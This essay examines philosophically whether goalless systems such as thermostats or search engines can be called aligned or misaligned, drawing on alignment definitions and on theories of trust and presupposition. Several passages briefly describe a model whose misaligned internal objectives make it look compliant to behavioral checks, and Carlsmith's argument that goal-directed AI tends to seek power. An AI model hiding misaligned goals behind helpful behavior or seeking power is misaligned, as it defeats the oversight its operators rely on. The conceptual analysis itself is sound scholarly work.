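# Can an AI system be neither aligned nor misaligned? Alignment verdicts and systems that are not agents

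## What an alignment verdict says, and the argument that it needs an agent

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people want or, more ambitiously, act according to human values. People in the field routinely make alignment verdicts, which are statements that a particular system is aligned or misaligned. They now make them about chatbots and programs that operate computers for their users, but they disagree about how much simpler a machine can be before calling it aligned or misaligned stops making sense.

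Someone who hears "this assistant is misaligned" will picture a program working towards something other than what its owner asked for. The sentence "this thermostat is misaligned" puzzles many people. If a thermostat keeps a room at 25 degrees when the dial reads 20, they would say that it is broken, or that someone hung it in a draught. Calling it misaligned seems to credit it with a purpose of its own. (Mechanics call wheels and shafts misaligned when they sit out of line, but that is a different use of the word.) Others hear nothing odd in the thermostat sentence, because for them a misaligned system is one that does not do what it should. The published definitions divide in the same way.

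### Agents, goals and targets

An agent is a system that pursues goals, which are outcomes it adjusts its behavior to bring about. A cat stalking a bird changes course when the bird moves, whereas a slate falling off a roof does not adjust its path to reach anything. Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of a goal explains a system's behavior, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) places it at the core of agency. The paper separates the question of whether an artificial system pursues goals from the questions of which goals it pursues and how they affect its behavior.

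A system's goals are distinct from both the purpose its makers had in mind and the quantity that engineers rewarded during training. A chair, for example, has a purpose but pursues nothing. Paul Christiano, a researcher who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, warned against confusing a system's goals with what it was optimized for. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that humans are trying to maximize fitness. Training could likewise produce a system that pursues something other than the training objective, or one that pursues nothing.

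The target is what we measure the system against. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of targets: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests, and values. We also have to say whose they are, because a bookkeeping program that faithfully carries out an embezzler's instructions is aligned with its user but with hardly anyone else.

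Großmann adds the condition that the target must be fixed before anyone looks at the results. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and after an accident almost any harm can plausibly be called "unintended". He gives the example of an AI system that invents the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its action would count as aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, judging by eventual consequences would mean retroactively calling the system misaligned, and the word would then mean little more than "something went wrong".

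### Five definitions

The following definitions span the range.

- Christiano: a system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He set this out in 2018 and repeated it in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021).
- Richard Ngo and Adam Bales: goals are misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective".
- Joe Carlsmith (2025): misaligned behavior is unintended behavior that arises specifically from problems with a system's objectives.
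- Leonard Dung (2024): a model is aligned if it pursues goals, has values or optimizes an objective function corresponding to those its designers want it to have. It is misaligned if it is not aligned.
- Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*: the alignment problem arises where a system's observed behavior differs from what its designers intend or its users expect.

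In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) compares three of these definitions. He classifies Ngo and Bales's as based on goals and Carlsmith's as based on behavior, and calls Dung a pluralist. A slightly different sorting is more useful for the thermostat. Under a motivational definition, alignment depends on what the system is trying to do or what goals it has. Christiano's definition is motivational, as is Ngo and Bales's. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, also apply "misaligned" to goals that are very undesirable from a human point of view. A behavioral definition considers only what the system does.

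Kaltenpoth and Müller's definition is behavioral. They list hallucinations, the factually wrong answers that language models sometimes give, as a main alignment concern, without asking what the model was trying to achieve. Großmann reports that recent working definitions from OpenAI and from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, are also based on conduct. They cover unauthorized, deceptive or otherwise unintended behavior, whether or not it does harm. The word "deceptive" still implies a motive, though, because deceiving someone ordinarily takes more than saying something false.

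Carlsmith calls behavior misaligned only when it results from a flaw in the system's objectives. His earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers intend it to supply towns A and B, but because of a flaw in its objectives, it supplies only town A during certain storms. Carlsmith calls this misaligned behavior. If the objectives had been sound and lightning had burnt out the line to town B, the designers would still not have got what they intended, but there would be no misalignment on Carlsmith's definition. A system with no objectives can never behave in a misaligned way in his sense, so on the present question he is closer to Christiano than to Kaltenpoth and Müller.

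Dung's definition mixes the two differently, by joining them with "or". Someone might accept that software that pushes a number up is optimizing an objective function, but hesitate to say that it has goals, let alone values.

The two types of definition can give opposite verdicts on the same system. Christiano imagines an assistant who buys apples because he believes his employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. Christiano considers the assistant aligned because he is trying to do what his employer wants. Judged by observed behavior, he is misaligned because he bought the wrong fruit. The verdicts can also be reversed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* points out that a system with misaligned internal objectives may be helpful and compliant because good behavior happens to serve those objectives, in which case someone who looks only at its behavior will judge it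 aligned.

### The category-error argument

If a motivational definition is right, there is a short argument that some systems are neither aligned nor misaligned.

1. An alignment verdict ascribes a relation between a system's goals and a target. "Aligned" means that the two agree, "misaligned" that they conflict.
2. Some systems have no goals.
3. Therefore no alignment verdict is true of those systems.

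On this view, to say that a thermostat is misaligned is what philosophers call a category error, like saying that the number seven is disloyal. Numbers are not the kind of thing that can be loyal or disloyal. The "neither" verdict is the claim that a system is neither aligned nor misaligned because it is not the kind of thing that can be either.

One formal definition has the first premise built into it. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) begins with two intelligent agents, a human and an AI, each with a utility function, that is, a rule that assigns every possible action a number according to how much the agent favors it. Write *u* for the human's function and *v* for the AI's. The AI is aligned with the human over a set of actions if, for any two actions *x* and *y* in the set,

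*u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) implies *v*(*x*) > *v*(*y*).

The formula means that whenever the human prefers one action to another, so does the AI. Suppose that a user prefers an honest answer to a flattering one. An AI that prefers flattery fails the condition. An indifferent AI, which gives both answers the same number, also fails, because it must rank the honest answer higher to be aligned. A stone has no function *v*, not even a flat one, so the formula cannot be true or false of it until someone supplies one. Only the stone's situation supports a "neither" verdict, but people who say that a machine "doesn't care" about them often confuse it with indifference.

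The argument has also been made about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) denies that these models have goals, intentions or values, and concludes that a model's misbehaviour cannot come from its aims diverging from ours, because it has no aims. On this account, when developers use alignment techniques such as selecting training data, training a model on people's ratings of its answers or adding filters, they are only constraining the conditions under which the model produces text and people receive it, rather than instilling aims.

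The second premise is hardly controversial by itself, since gravel is an example. The controversial step is applying it to a particular system, which requires the further claim that *this* system has no goals. *Asymmetric Communication* makes that claim about all language models, and a reader who doubts it can accept the rest of the argument without accepting the conclusion. Besides concluding that language models are neither aligned nor misaligned, the paper redefines "alignment" as "constraint engineering" within human communication.

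### Contradictories and contraries

The argument also depends on the first premise using "misaligned" to mean that goals and target conflict. If "misaligned" meant only that they do not agree, the conclusion would not follow.

Logicians call two predicates contradictories if exactly one of them is true of any given thing, as with "red" and "not red". Two predicates are contraries if they cannot both be true of the same thing but can both be false of it. "Generous" and "mean" are contraries, because nobody is both at once, but someone who tips the customary amount is neither.

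Dung counts any model that is not aligned as misaligned, so no third verdict is possible. If this rule applies to all objects, a stone is misaligned, because it pursues no goals and therefore none that anybody wants it to have. The conclusion of the category-error argument would then be false, since "misaligned" would be true of every object without goals. But people who warn about misaligned AI are not worried about objects like stones, so there must be a mistake somewhere in this reasoning.

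Dung could answer that he was defining a property of AI models, so the definition doesn't apply to stones. That is fair, but he would then need a reason to limit the definition to AI models. If the reason is that stones cannot have goals, the definition relies on the same idea as the category-error argument. If the definition simply covers all AI models, then any AI model without goals counts as misaligned for the same reason the stone did. Dung avoids most such cases by requiring very little for a system to have a goal.

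Some of Christiano's statements imply that every system is either aligned or misaligned, while others suggest that some are neither. In the interview with Filan, he called a system misaligned "if it's not trying to do what we want it to do". By that definition, anything that isn't aligned is misaligned, even a stone. But his next sentence describes the typical bad case as a system working at cross purposes to humanity, such as one that wants paperclips when people want to flourish, and a stone doesn't work at cross purposes to anyone. In 2018 he had also allowed that it may not be meaningful to ask about alignment for an assistant that can't recognize or communicate with its operator. The remark to Filan is probably just loose, since the conversation was about very powerful AI, where such weak systems don't come up.

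Ordinary English usage suggests that "aligned" and "misaligned" are contraries, meaning that a system can't be both but can be neither. Words that begin with "mis-" usually describe something done badly, so they don't apply to a thing that doesn't do it at all. For example, a blank page is not misspelled, and a stone does not misbehave.

Contraries such as "generous" and "mean" leave room both between them and outside them. Someone who tips the customary amount is between them, since he could be either but falls in the middle. A stone, which can't be either, is outside them. AI systems could occupy both positions. Suppose an agent does its assigned work but also has a goal of keeping its log files in alphabetical order, which nobody asked for and nobody minds. By Ngo and Bales's standard the goal is not undesirable, but it would be a stretch to say people wanted it, so the agent is somewhere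 in the middle as far as this goal is concerned. That is different from a "neither" verdict, which is for things outside the pair. Philosophers of language disagree about whether "the stone is not aligned" is then true, or neither true nor false.

### Three replies

One can answer the category-error argument by changing the definition, by finding goals in the system, or by accepting the conclusion.

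Changing the definition means rejecting the first premise. On a behavioral definition, the faulty thermostat is misaligned, while the stone in the field is not, because nobody intended it to do anything. Some of the most serious worries about AI still apply under this definition. Carlsmith argues that agents with bad objectives will tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. He concedes that talk of agents and planning might mislead here, so he sketches a version without it. If a system behaves in ways that promote a certain outcome across a wide range of complex circumstances, we should expect it to do the same in some new circumstance. If gaining power would promote that outcome there, we should expect the system to seek power. This argument doesn't require the system to want anything, but, as Carlsmith says, it depends heavily on the assumption that the behavior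 will carry over.

A purely behavioral definition of misalignment is too broad. A contributor to an online forum asks, *Is every undesired behavior an AI system exhibits "misalignment", regardless of the cause?*, and offers an invented incident report about route-planning software. After seven collisions on one stretch of road, a bug makes the software treat each collision as a separate reason to divert 400 vehicles an hour onto the same county road, for a total of 2,800. The county road has no cell reception, so the software does not detect the resulting jam and keeps sending cars into it. Neither the designers nor the drivers wanted this, so the software is "misaligned" under a behavioral definition. But an engineer can't learn where to look from that word, as she could from "two interacting bugs and a dead zone".

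The second reply keeps the definition but disputes the claim that the system has no goals. In Dung's version, a system has a goal whenever ascribing one helps to predict, understand or control what it does, an idea he draws from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program has the goal of capturing the queen if ascribing that goal makes the program easier to predict. A related reply bases the verdict on something looser than goals. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, says current systems seem misaligned but doubts that they have coherent misaligned goals or sabotage anything on purpose. It attributes much of their behavior to a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training, and still regards the problem as potentially catastrophic if it goes unsolved. If such motivations are enough, the first premise should cover drives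 and habits as well as goals, and many fewer AI systems will count as neither aligned nor misaligned. But a notion broad enough to cover a muddled chatbot may also cover the thermostat.

Anyone who accepts the conclusion has to describe the faults of goalless systems in other words, as malfunctions, design errors or misuse. This is a minor inconvenience, as long as nobody mistakes "neither aligned nor misaligned" for "safe". Großmann observes that an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may fail to cause any, so people tend to infer too much from even a correct verdict. If a mechanical relay replaced the AI system in Carlsmith's example and cut off town B's electricity whenever the wind passed a certain speed, the relay would have no goals and would be neither aligned nor misaligned, but the town would still lose power.

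## A climbing rope that snaps: loyalty, betrayal and trust as a model

Suppose a climber falls, her rope snaps, and she breaks a leg. She can say that the rope failed or that she should have replaced it years ago, but if she called it disloyal, her friends would think she was joking. The rope doesn't seem to have been loyal when it held, either. According to the category-error argument, a system without goals is likewise neither aligned nor misaligned.

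If a climbing partner lent her the rope and promised that it had never been near battery acid, which ruins nylon, but knew that it had, then he betrayed her. The rope itself is the same as before. Philosophers have studied this difference between the partner and the rope mostly as a question about trust. Trust is not quite the same as loyalty, but people call a breach of either "betrayal".

### Betrayal and disappointment

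In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that we trust people only when we rely on their good will towards us, and not merely on their habits or their fear of security guards. In her example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them.

Baier distinguished trusting something from merely relying on it. Her example of Kant shows that we can merely rely on a person, but reliance is the only option with a rope, because a rope has no good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* extends her point to alarm clocks, which can disappoint their owners by breaking but cannot betray them.

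Karen Jones stated the rule about objects explicitly in 1996, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*: "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted." She reasoned that only things with wills can have good wills, and she counted firms and government bodies among them. Because she includes artificial agents, her rule excludes the rope because it has no will, not because it is manufactured. An AI system with something like a will could therefore qualify.

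But good will is a poor test of trust. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her, and people often trust strangers without supposing that those strangers feel good will toward them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones later abandoned her own theory. She worried that if "good will" covered every decent motive, it would mean little more than having some positive motive.

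### Commitment and the third verdict

In 2014 the philosopher Katherine Hawley proposed defining trust in terms of commitment instead. Jonathan Tallant quotes her definitions in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (2017). You trust people to do something if you believe they have a commitment to do it and you rely on them to meet it. You distrust them if you believe they have the commitment but do not rely on them to meet it. Relying on people means acting on the supposition that they will do the thing, which you can do without being sure that they will.

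| | You rely on them | You do not rely on them |
|---|---|---|
| You believe they have a commitment | Trust | Distrust |
| You do not believe they have one | Mere reliance | Mere non-reliance |

Commitments can be spoken or unspoken, weighty or trivial, and some come with a role whether one wants them or not. Katherine Hawley imagines eating the leftovers of a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work. If he brings less one day, she goes hungry, but he has not betrayed her. But if they regularly eat together and discuss the next day's menu, she can reasonably expect an apology. Distrust also requires a commitment. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of someone who doesn't rely on her friends to buy her champagne five days a week, though it would be strange to say that she distrusts them.

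The rope belongs in the bottom row of the table. The climber trusted her partner but only relied on the rope, because it had made no promise and taken on no role.

In Hawley's most useful example, two armed strangers meet in the desert in the Wild West. There is a truce of sorts in town, but everyone knows there are no rules in the desert. Each stranger may try to predict whether the other will shoot, but according to Hawley, neither should trust or distrust the other to hold fire, because neither has committed to doing so. Shooting would therefore not make a stranger untrustworthy, though it would show many other vices.

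This is the best existing model for a "neither" verdict on AI systems, mainly because the verdict follows from the definitions and doesn't depend on an intuition about what kind of thing a rope is. Trusting or distrusting something requires believing that it has a commitment, so neither attitude fits a thing that has none. The category-error argument has the same structure, with goals in place of commitments.

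The desert example also shows that the verdict is separate from any judgment about safety. The stranger may kill you, and Hawley grants that the stranger has a moral obligation not to. He is also an agent, and could be as untrustworthy as anyone once he is back in town. "Neither" can therefore be right about one matter and wrong about another, even for the same person.

Hawley thought that rival theories had neglected distrust. Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, retells one of her examples, in which an honourable person campaigns to have Hawley imprisoned for imaginary crimes. The campaigner bears Hawley ill will, and Hawley cannot rely on the campaigner for help. If distrust were just non-reliance plus a low opinion of someone's motives, Hawley would have to distrust the campaigner. But she need not, because the campaigner is entirely honest and open.

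All this does not carry over neatly to AI, because Hawley's definitions describe the attitudes of the person who trusts, whereas an alignment verdict describes the system. By Hawley's definition, a climber who sincerely believed her rope had promised to hold her would trust it, and her mistake would lie in the belief. Tallant likewise says of the desert case that a traveller who wrongly thinks the stranger has a commitment not to shoot, and leaves his own gun in its holster, does trust him.

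The closer counterpart of "aligned" is therefore "trustworthy". Hawley says being trustworthy requires making sure that our commitments do not outstrip our actions. If that were the only requirement, every rope would be trustworthy, since a rope has no commitments. To avoid that result, we have to reserve the word for things that can take on commitments. Dung's definition of "misaligned" needed the same kind of restriction to exclude stones.

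### A shopper who buys elsewhere

In 2017, Tallant objected to the top row of the table. Hilary is thinking of ordering a Christmas present from an online shop that promises to deliver in time. She has used the shop before, knows the staff, and does not doubt them. But she remembers that a local store sells the same thing for less, and she buys it there because she likes to support local companies. She believes that the online shop has a commitment and does not rely on it, so by Hawley's definition she distrusts it. Yet she plainly doesn't, since she could truthfully tell the staff that she trusts them.

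A company is a slightly awkward example, because Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups, as Bennett (2023) reports in *Trusting groups*. But Tallant also has a case with individuals. Alice promises to water Ethel's plants while Ethel is on holiday. Ethel does not distrust Alice, but she gives the job to Alistair instead because he has been having personal problems and it would get him out of the house.

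Tallant amends the definitions. You now distrust people only if your reservations about their reliability are the reason you don't rely on them. You trust them only if you rely on them or, when you have no occasion to, believe you could. Kelsall drops the requirement of actual reliance and holds that to trust people, you must believe they would keep the commitment if you relied on them.

The verdict on the stranger in the desert stays the same after Tallant's repair, since he still has no commitment. But the repair also creates a new way of neither trusting nor distrusting. Suppose that Hilary had seen the online shop's promise and bought locally without considering whether the shop was reliable. She would have no reservations about the shop and no belief that she could rely on it, so she would neither trust nor distrust it. Reading its customer reviews might change that, but no research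 would show that a rope had a commitment. People who decline to call a new AI system aligned or misaligned may likewise mean either that nobody has checked or that there is nothing to check. Only those who mean the latter are giving the "neither" verdict.

By 2022 Tallant had come to think that trust should not be explained in terms of commitment. In one of his examples, a sprinter sincerely commits to winning a race he is very unlikely to win. A gambler who stakes his last money on the sprinter believes in that commitment and relies on it, but hardly trusts him to win. Tallant now says that you trust something to act in a certain way if you believe that it *ought* to, and that it would if called upon.

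"Ought" has a moral sense, as in "people ought to keep promises", and a predictive sense, as in "the ladder ought to take your weight". On Tallant's account, a climber who thinks her sound, well-kept rope ought to hold trusts it, though she cannot blame it for snapping. Tallant can still distinguish trusting objects from relying on them. Someone who spent the money for new windows on a holiday may rely on rickety ones to keep burglars out without thinking that the windows ought to do so.

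### Trust without questions

C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) goes further in defending trust in ropes. Nguyen accepts Baier's test, which treats a sense of betrayal as the sign of trust, and argues that people can feel betrayed by objects.

Nguyen starts from how people talk. Climbers speak of trusting the rope, and when it fails they feel something sharper than disappointment. One survivor of an earthquake described the ground's betrayal as "the ultimate treachery". People still have to rely on the ground after an earthquake, but they lose the ability to walk on it without thinking about it. Nguyen noticed a similar change in himself after another driver swerved across a country highway and hit him head-on. He thought no worse of other drivers' good will and relied on them just as much, but he could no longer put them out of his mind.

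He concludes from cases like these that one form of trust is "an attitude of not questioning" that something will do its job. A climber who trusts a rope in this way is disposed both to accept at once that it will hold and to turn aside doubts about it. Strong evidence can still overcome this trust. Good reasons alone do not produce it, since beginners who know that modern ropes don't break in standard conditions may still climb in fear. Arno Ilgner, who trains climbers, has them jump off the wall repeatedly until falling bores them.

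Nguyen explains why a broken rope should feel like betrayal by comparing it to a failing part of ourselves. People feel betrayed by a failing memory or a shaking hand, although a memory cannot make promises or bear anyone good will. They react sharply because the memory had been working as a part of them. We bring outside objects into our thinking and acting in much the same way, by not questioning them. Someone who trusts her phone's calendar, for example, simply goes to the events it lists. Nguyen agrees with Hawley that a collapsing shelf is only annoying. But when a car's steering fails, the driver loses something she was acting through, and he calls her reaction a kind of alienation, which is either a type of betrayal or close to it. He does not claim that anyone can morally criticize a car or a rope.

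Against the suggestion that the climber is really angry with the rope's makers, Nguyen argues that whether she should trust an old rope depends on how people have used and abused it since it was made, which the makers' intentions cannot settle. Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, makes a related point about cars. A driver who turns the key relies on the ignition itself, since no employee of the manufacturer makes it fire. Nickel thinks that we feel entitled to a device's performance, partly because the device is meant to perform, and that we can therefore be angry with it without blaming anyone. A gambler has no such entitlement to heads, so it makes no sense for him to be angry with the coin.

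Like Hawley, Nguyen distinguishes three attitudes, but his neutral one lies between trust and distrust. For example, a walker with this neutral attitude toward an ordinary hiking path neither ignores the ground nor worries about each step, but reacts to bumps as they come. She could also trust or distrust the path, so on his account being an object doesn't prevent something from being trusted or distrusted.

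Nguyen's definition gives awkward results when applied to trust between people. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, points out that it would count Kant's neighbours as trusting him once they stopped checking his punctuality, although Baier had used them to illustrate reliance without trust. It also seems possible to trust someone while still monitoring what he does. Nguyen offers his account as one form of trust among others, which reduces the problem, but Viehoff doubts that both accounts can so easily be called accounts of trust when they disagree about the same cases.

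Viehoff also argues that the agent-only view has a neglected drawback, since it limits our ability to distrust things that are not agents. Nguyen quotes a trail-running manual's advice not to trust wooden bridges and stiles. A runner may have to cross the bridge anyway, so the advice is to pay attention while relying on it. Telling her that bridges are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy would be correct by Hawley's definitions, but it wouldn't help her. Calling the bridge "unreliable" would help, provided that people still understand the word as a warning.

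Under Nguyen's argument, people could speak of trusting AI systems and being betrayed by them much more often than under Hawley's, but they could draw no new conclusions about the systems' motives. Suppose a user lets an online system guide her attention, and its operators change how it works without telling her. Nguyen worries about such changes, and he calls people gullible if they build new technology into their lives too readily. The user could say that the system betrayed her, whether or not it has goals. She would mean that something she had used almost as a part of herself had stopped working as one. She could not conclude from this that the system had turned against her or would resist repair. To call it misaligned on these grounds, she would need a behavioral definition of misalignment.

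The climber's complaint that the rope betrayed her would also depend on her own attitude. If two climbers share a rope, one may have stopped thinking about it while the other anxiously inspects every metre. When it snaps, it betrays only the first. But whether an AI system is trying to do what its operator wants does not depend on how closely anyone was watching it.

### Loyal and aligned

Loyalty requires somebody with motives, a party to be loyal to, a relationship between them, and a possible temptation to defect. An employee who has never had another job offer may still be loyal, but only because it makes sense to ask what she would do if one came. Baier includes a similar possibility in trust, which she describes as accepting that others could bear us ill will while not expecting them to. A motivational alignment verdict requires only some of these conditions.

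| Condition | Loyalty | Motivational alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Motives or goals | Required | Required |
| More than correct behavior | Required | Required |
| A party or standard to be measured against | Required | Required |
| A relationship or commitment | Required | Not required |
| A possible temptation to defect | Required | Not required |

Loyalty and betrayal both require motives, which a rope lacks. Because motives matter, correct behavior is not enough. Hinchman observes that someone can do exactly what you trusted her to do and still betray your trust, for instance if she did it only under coercion. Likewise, good behavior that merely serves unwanted goals does not make a system aligned in Christiano's sense. Judgments of trustworthiness and alignment also depend on whose side one asks about. In her Tanner Lectures, Baier remarks that the members of a death squad may be wholly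 trustworthy coworkers, much as the embezzler's bookkeeping program was aligned with the embezzler.

Misalignment, unlike disloyalty, does not require a relationship. If the stranger in the desert is instead a machine that nobody controls any longer and whose goal is to kill travellers, it cannot be disloyal to them, because it has made no commitment and has no relationship with them. An invading army is likewise not disloyal to the country it invades. But the machine's goal is undesirable from a human perspective, which is all that Ngo and Bales require for misalignment.

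Loyalty also differs from alignment in that it may require the possibility of temptation. A system that wanted only to do what its operator wants could not be moved by any bribe or threat. Christiano would readily call it aligned, but it is much less clear that it would be loyal, because it could never be tempted to put anything else first.

In Hawley's account, the "neither" verdict on the rope is secure because commitments are fairly easy to trace. People can ask what the climber's partner said or what his role required, and the rope made no commitments. An alignment verdict depends on goals, which people can't look up in a promise or job description. People also disagree about what counts as a goal, so a "neither" verdict on a program will usually be less secure than one on a rope.

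## A search engine and the sentence "it is not aligned"

Imagine a search engine that finds pages containing the words someone types and sorts them with a fixed formula. The formula gives extra points to firms that pay the operator, so a woman looking for a plumber has to scroll past six advertisers to reach a good one nearby. A consumer group publishes a complaint that says, "The search engine is not aligned with its users." Suppose the search engine is not an agent, because it applies its formula and pursues no goals. Is the complaint true?

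On a behavioral definition, the complaint that the search engine is not aligned is obviously true. On a motivational definition, two answers are reasonable. One is that the complaint is true because the engine has no goals, and so none that agree with what its users want. The other is that the complaint implies the engine has goals of the wrong sort, and so misdescribes it as badly as "the search engine is aligned" would. The choice also affects the "neither" verdict, because calling the engine neither aligned nor misaligned includes saying that it is not aligned. Philosophers of language have argued about the same choice for over a century, usually using the example of a nonexistent king of France.

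### The present King of France

In *On Denoting*, Russell (1905) discussed the sentence "the present King of France is bald". France had no king. By the law of excluded middle, either a statement or its denial is true, so the king must be either bald or not bald. But if we listed all the things that are bald and all the things that are not, he would be on neither list.

His own solution was to read the sentence as claiming that someone is now King of France, that nobody else is, and that this person is bald. The first claim is false, so the whole sentence is false. "The present King of France is not bald" can mean two things. If it means that there is such a king and he has hair, it is also false. If it means that the original sentence is false, it is true. It has a truth value on either reading.

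The same analysis applies to the consumer group's sentence. The search engine exists, but the goals that a motivational definition requires do not, so the phrase "the search engine's goals" refers to nothing, much like "the present King of France". On this definition, "The search engine is aligned" means that it has goals and they agree with what users want, and "The search engine is misaligned" means that it has goals and they conflict with what users want. Both are false because the engine has no goals. The complaint that it is "not aligned" is false if it means that the engine has goals that don't agree with what users want, but true if it only denies that the engine has goals that do agree.

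P. F. Strawson argued in 1950 that someone who calls the King of France bald today says something neither true nor false. In a passage that Yablo quotes in *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, he wrote that the question of truth or falsity "simply did not arise", because there was no such person. Strawson distinguished a sentence from its use. The sentence about the king is meaningful, as Cohen (2008) explains, but on Strawson's view nobody who has used it in the last two hundred years has said anything true or false.

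For Strawson, the sentence presupposes that France has a king. A presupposition is something that a sentence and its negation both take for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives a definition in Strawson's spirit, on which one sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false. If the second is false, the first is neither true nor false, which is called a truth-value gap. So if "aligned" presupposes that a system has goals, and the search engine has none, then neither "the search engine is aligned" nor "the search engine is not aligned" is true.

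Russell eventually replied that he and Strawson disagreed only about the word "false", as Tensmeyer (2012) reports in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*. Martin (1987), in *Alternative Semantics for Propositional Logic*, also describes the dispute as one about how widely that word applies. Russell applied it to every meaningful sentence that isn't true, while Strawson applied it only to those whose presuppositions hold. The difference may matter little for the sentence about the king, but it matters more for the "neither" verdict, which contains two negations and is true on one account but not the other.

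### Green numbers

Since the search engine exists, a closer comparison may be a sentence about a real thing of the wrong kind, such as "the number two is green". Philosophers usually call these sentences category mistakes, or category errors. Ofra Magidor's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Category Mistakes*, warns that they are hard to define. The typical dictionary definition, that a category mistake assigns to something a quality that properly belongs only to things of another category, is too broad. It also covers "two is odd", which assigns to two a quality that only odd numbers have but is just false. People recognize category mistakes by a particular kind of strangeness. So showing that no search engine is aligned isn't enough to show that calling one aligned is a category mistake.

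Philosophers and linguists disagree about what causes the oddness. Gilbert Ryle, who coined the term "category mistake", thought such sentences were meaningless, and most philosophers in the 1940s and 50s agreed. W. V. O. Quine thought this view was "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". Reports of what people say or think are a problem for the view. "Jane dreamt that her toothbrush is pregnant" makes sense, which is hard to explain if "her toothbrush is pregnant" means nothing. "The consumer group believes that the search engine is misaligned" also makes sense, and could be true whatever the engine is like.

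Others hold that category mistakes have a meaning but no truth value. On this view, a report of Jane's dream can be true even if what she dreamt is neither true nor false.

Another view is that these sentences are false, and sound odd because they are too obviously false to be worth saying. But "2 + 2 = 5" is obviously false and doesn't sound odd in the same way. On this view, "The number two isn't green" should be obviously true, yet it sounds as odd as "The number two is green". People who hold this view can answer that obvious truths aren't worth saying either, but that doesn't explain why "2 + 2 = 5" sounds so different.

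The remaining view treats category mistakes as failures of presupposition. If "is green" presupposes that its subject has a color, we would expect "The number two is not green" to sound odd too, and it does. We would also expect the oddness to disappear from "If numbers have colors, then the number two is green", because the first half states what the second half presupposes. That sentence is peculiar, but people can follow it and argue about it. On one version of the view, a sentence whose presupposition fails is neither true nor false, as Strawson thought, and on another it is false as well as odd.

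Magidor has also argued that these words presuppose something narrower than membership in a general category. She imagines a philosopher who says that afterimages have colors, as concrete objects do, and adds, "This afterimage, for example, is green." One may disagree with the philosopher, but the last sentence isn't odd, even though an afterimage is not a concrete object. So "green" seems to presuppose that a thing has a color, rather than that it is a concrete object. By the same reasoning, "aligned" might presuppose only that a system has something that can agree or conflict with the target, rather than that it is an agent. The order in which a search engine lists pages is such a thing.

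### Testing "loyal" and "aligned"

Linguists test for presuppositions by negating a sentence, turning it into a question or putting it in an if-clause, and checking which implications remain. "It's the knave that stole the tarts" implies both that the knave broke the law and that somebody stole the tarts. Only the second implication remains in "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts", "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" and "If it's the knave that stole the tarts, he will be punished". The theft is therefore a presupposition, while the knave's guilt is an ordinary implication.

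Using several tests is safer than using one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "the pie is tasty" and "the pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, so the negation test alone would classify this suggestion as a presupposition. But "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that the speaker hasn't tried it.

The table applies the three tests to the list of results that the search engine produces.

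| Test | "Loyal" | "Aligned" |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The ranking is not loyal to users. | The ranking is not aligned with what users want. |
| Question | Is the ranking loyal to users? | Is the ranking aligned with what users want? |
| "If" clause | If the ranking is loyal to users, they will come back. | If the ranking is aligned with what users want, they will come back. |

The sentences with "loyal" all sound odd, and they seem to presuppose that a ranking has loyalties. As with the green numbers, they stop sounding odd when an "if" clause supplies the missing assumption: "If rankings have loyalties, this one is loyal to the advertisers." But a manager could ask the question about "aligned" in any meeting, and an engineer could answer it by comparing the results with a survey of users, without anyone assuming that the ranking wanted anything.

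Yablo describes another test. If someone says, "I'm picking my guru up at the airport," a listener can reply, "Hey, I didn't know you had a guru." It would be silly to reply, "Hey, I didn't know you were going to the airport," because the speaker was announcing the trip and only presupposing the guru. If the engineer told the manager that the ranking was not aligned with what users want, the reply "Hey, I didn't know it had goals" would be a joke or a misunderstanding.

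A ranking is a list, and is even less like an agent than the program that made it. If the ordinary word "aligned" presupposed an agent, it should sound worse applied to the list than to the program, but it sounds fine. This is good evidence that the ordinary word doesn't presuppose an agent, and that any such presupposition comes from a technical definition.

The evidence is limited because "aligned" may have more than one ordinary sense. People say that a senator is aligned with the oil companies, meaning he takes their side. "Is the search engine aligned with the oil companies?" suggests taking sides much more strongly than the manager's question did. The consumer group wrote "aligned with its users", which names a group of people rather than a standard, so its complaint is somewhat closer to the remark about the senator. The group could have written "aligned with what its users want" without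 weakening its complaint. The same difference may explain why "this thermostat is misaligned" puzzles people. The sentence mentions no target, whereas "the thermostat's setting is not aligned with what the tenants want" is unremarkable.

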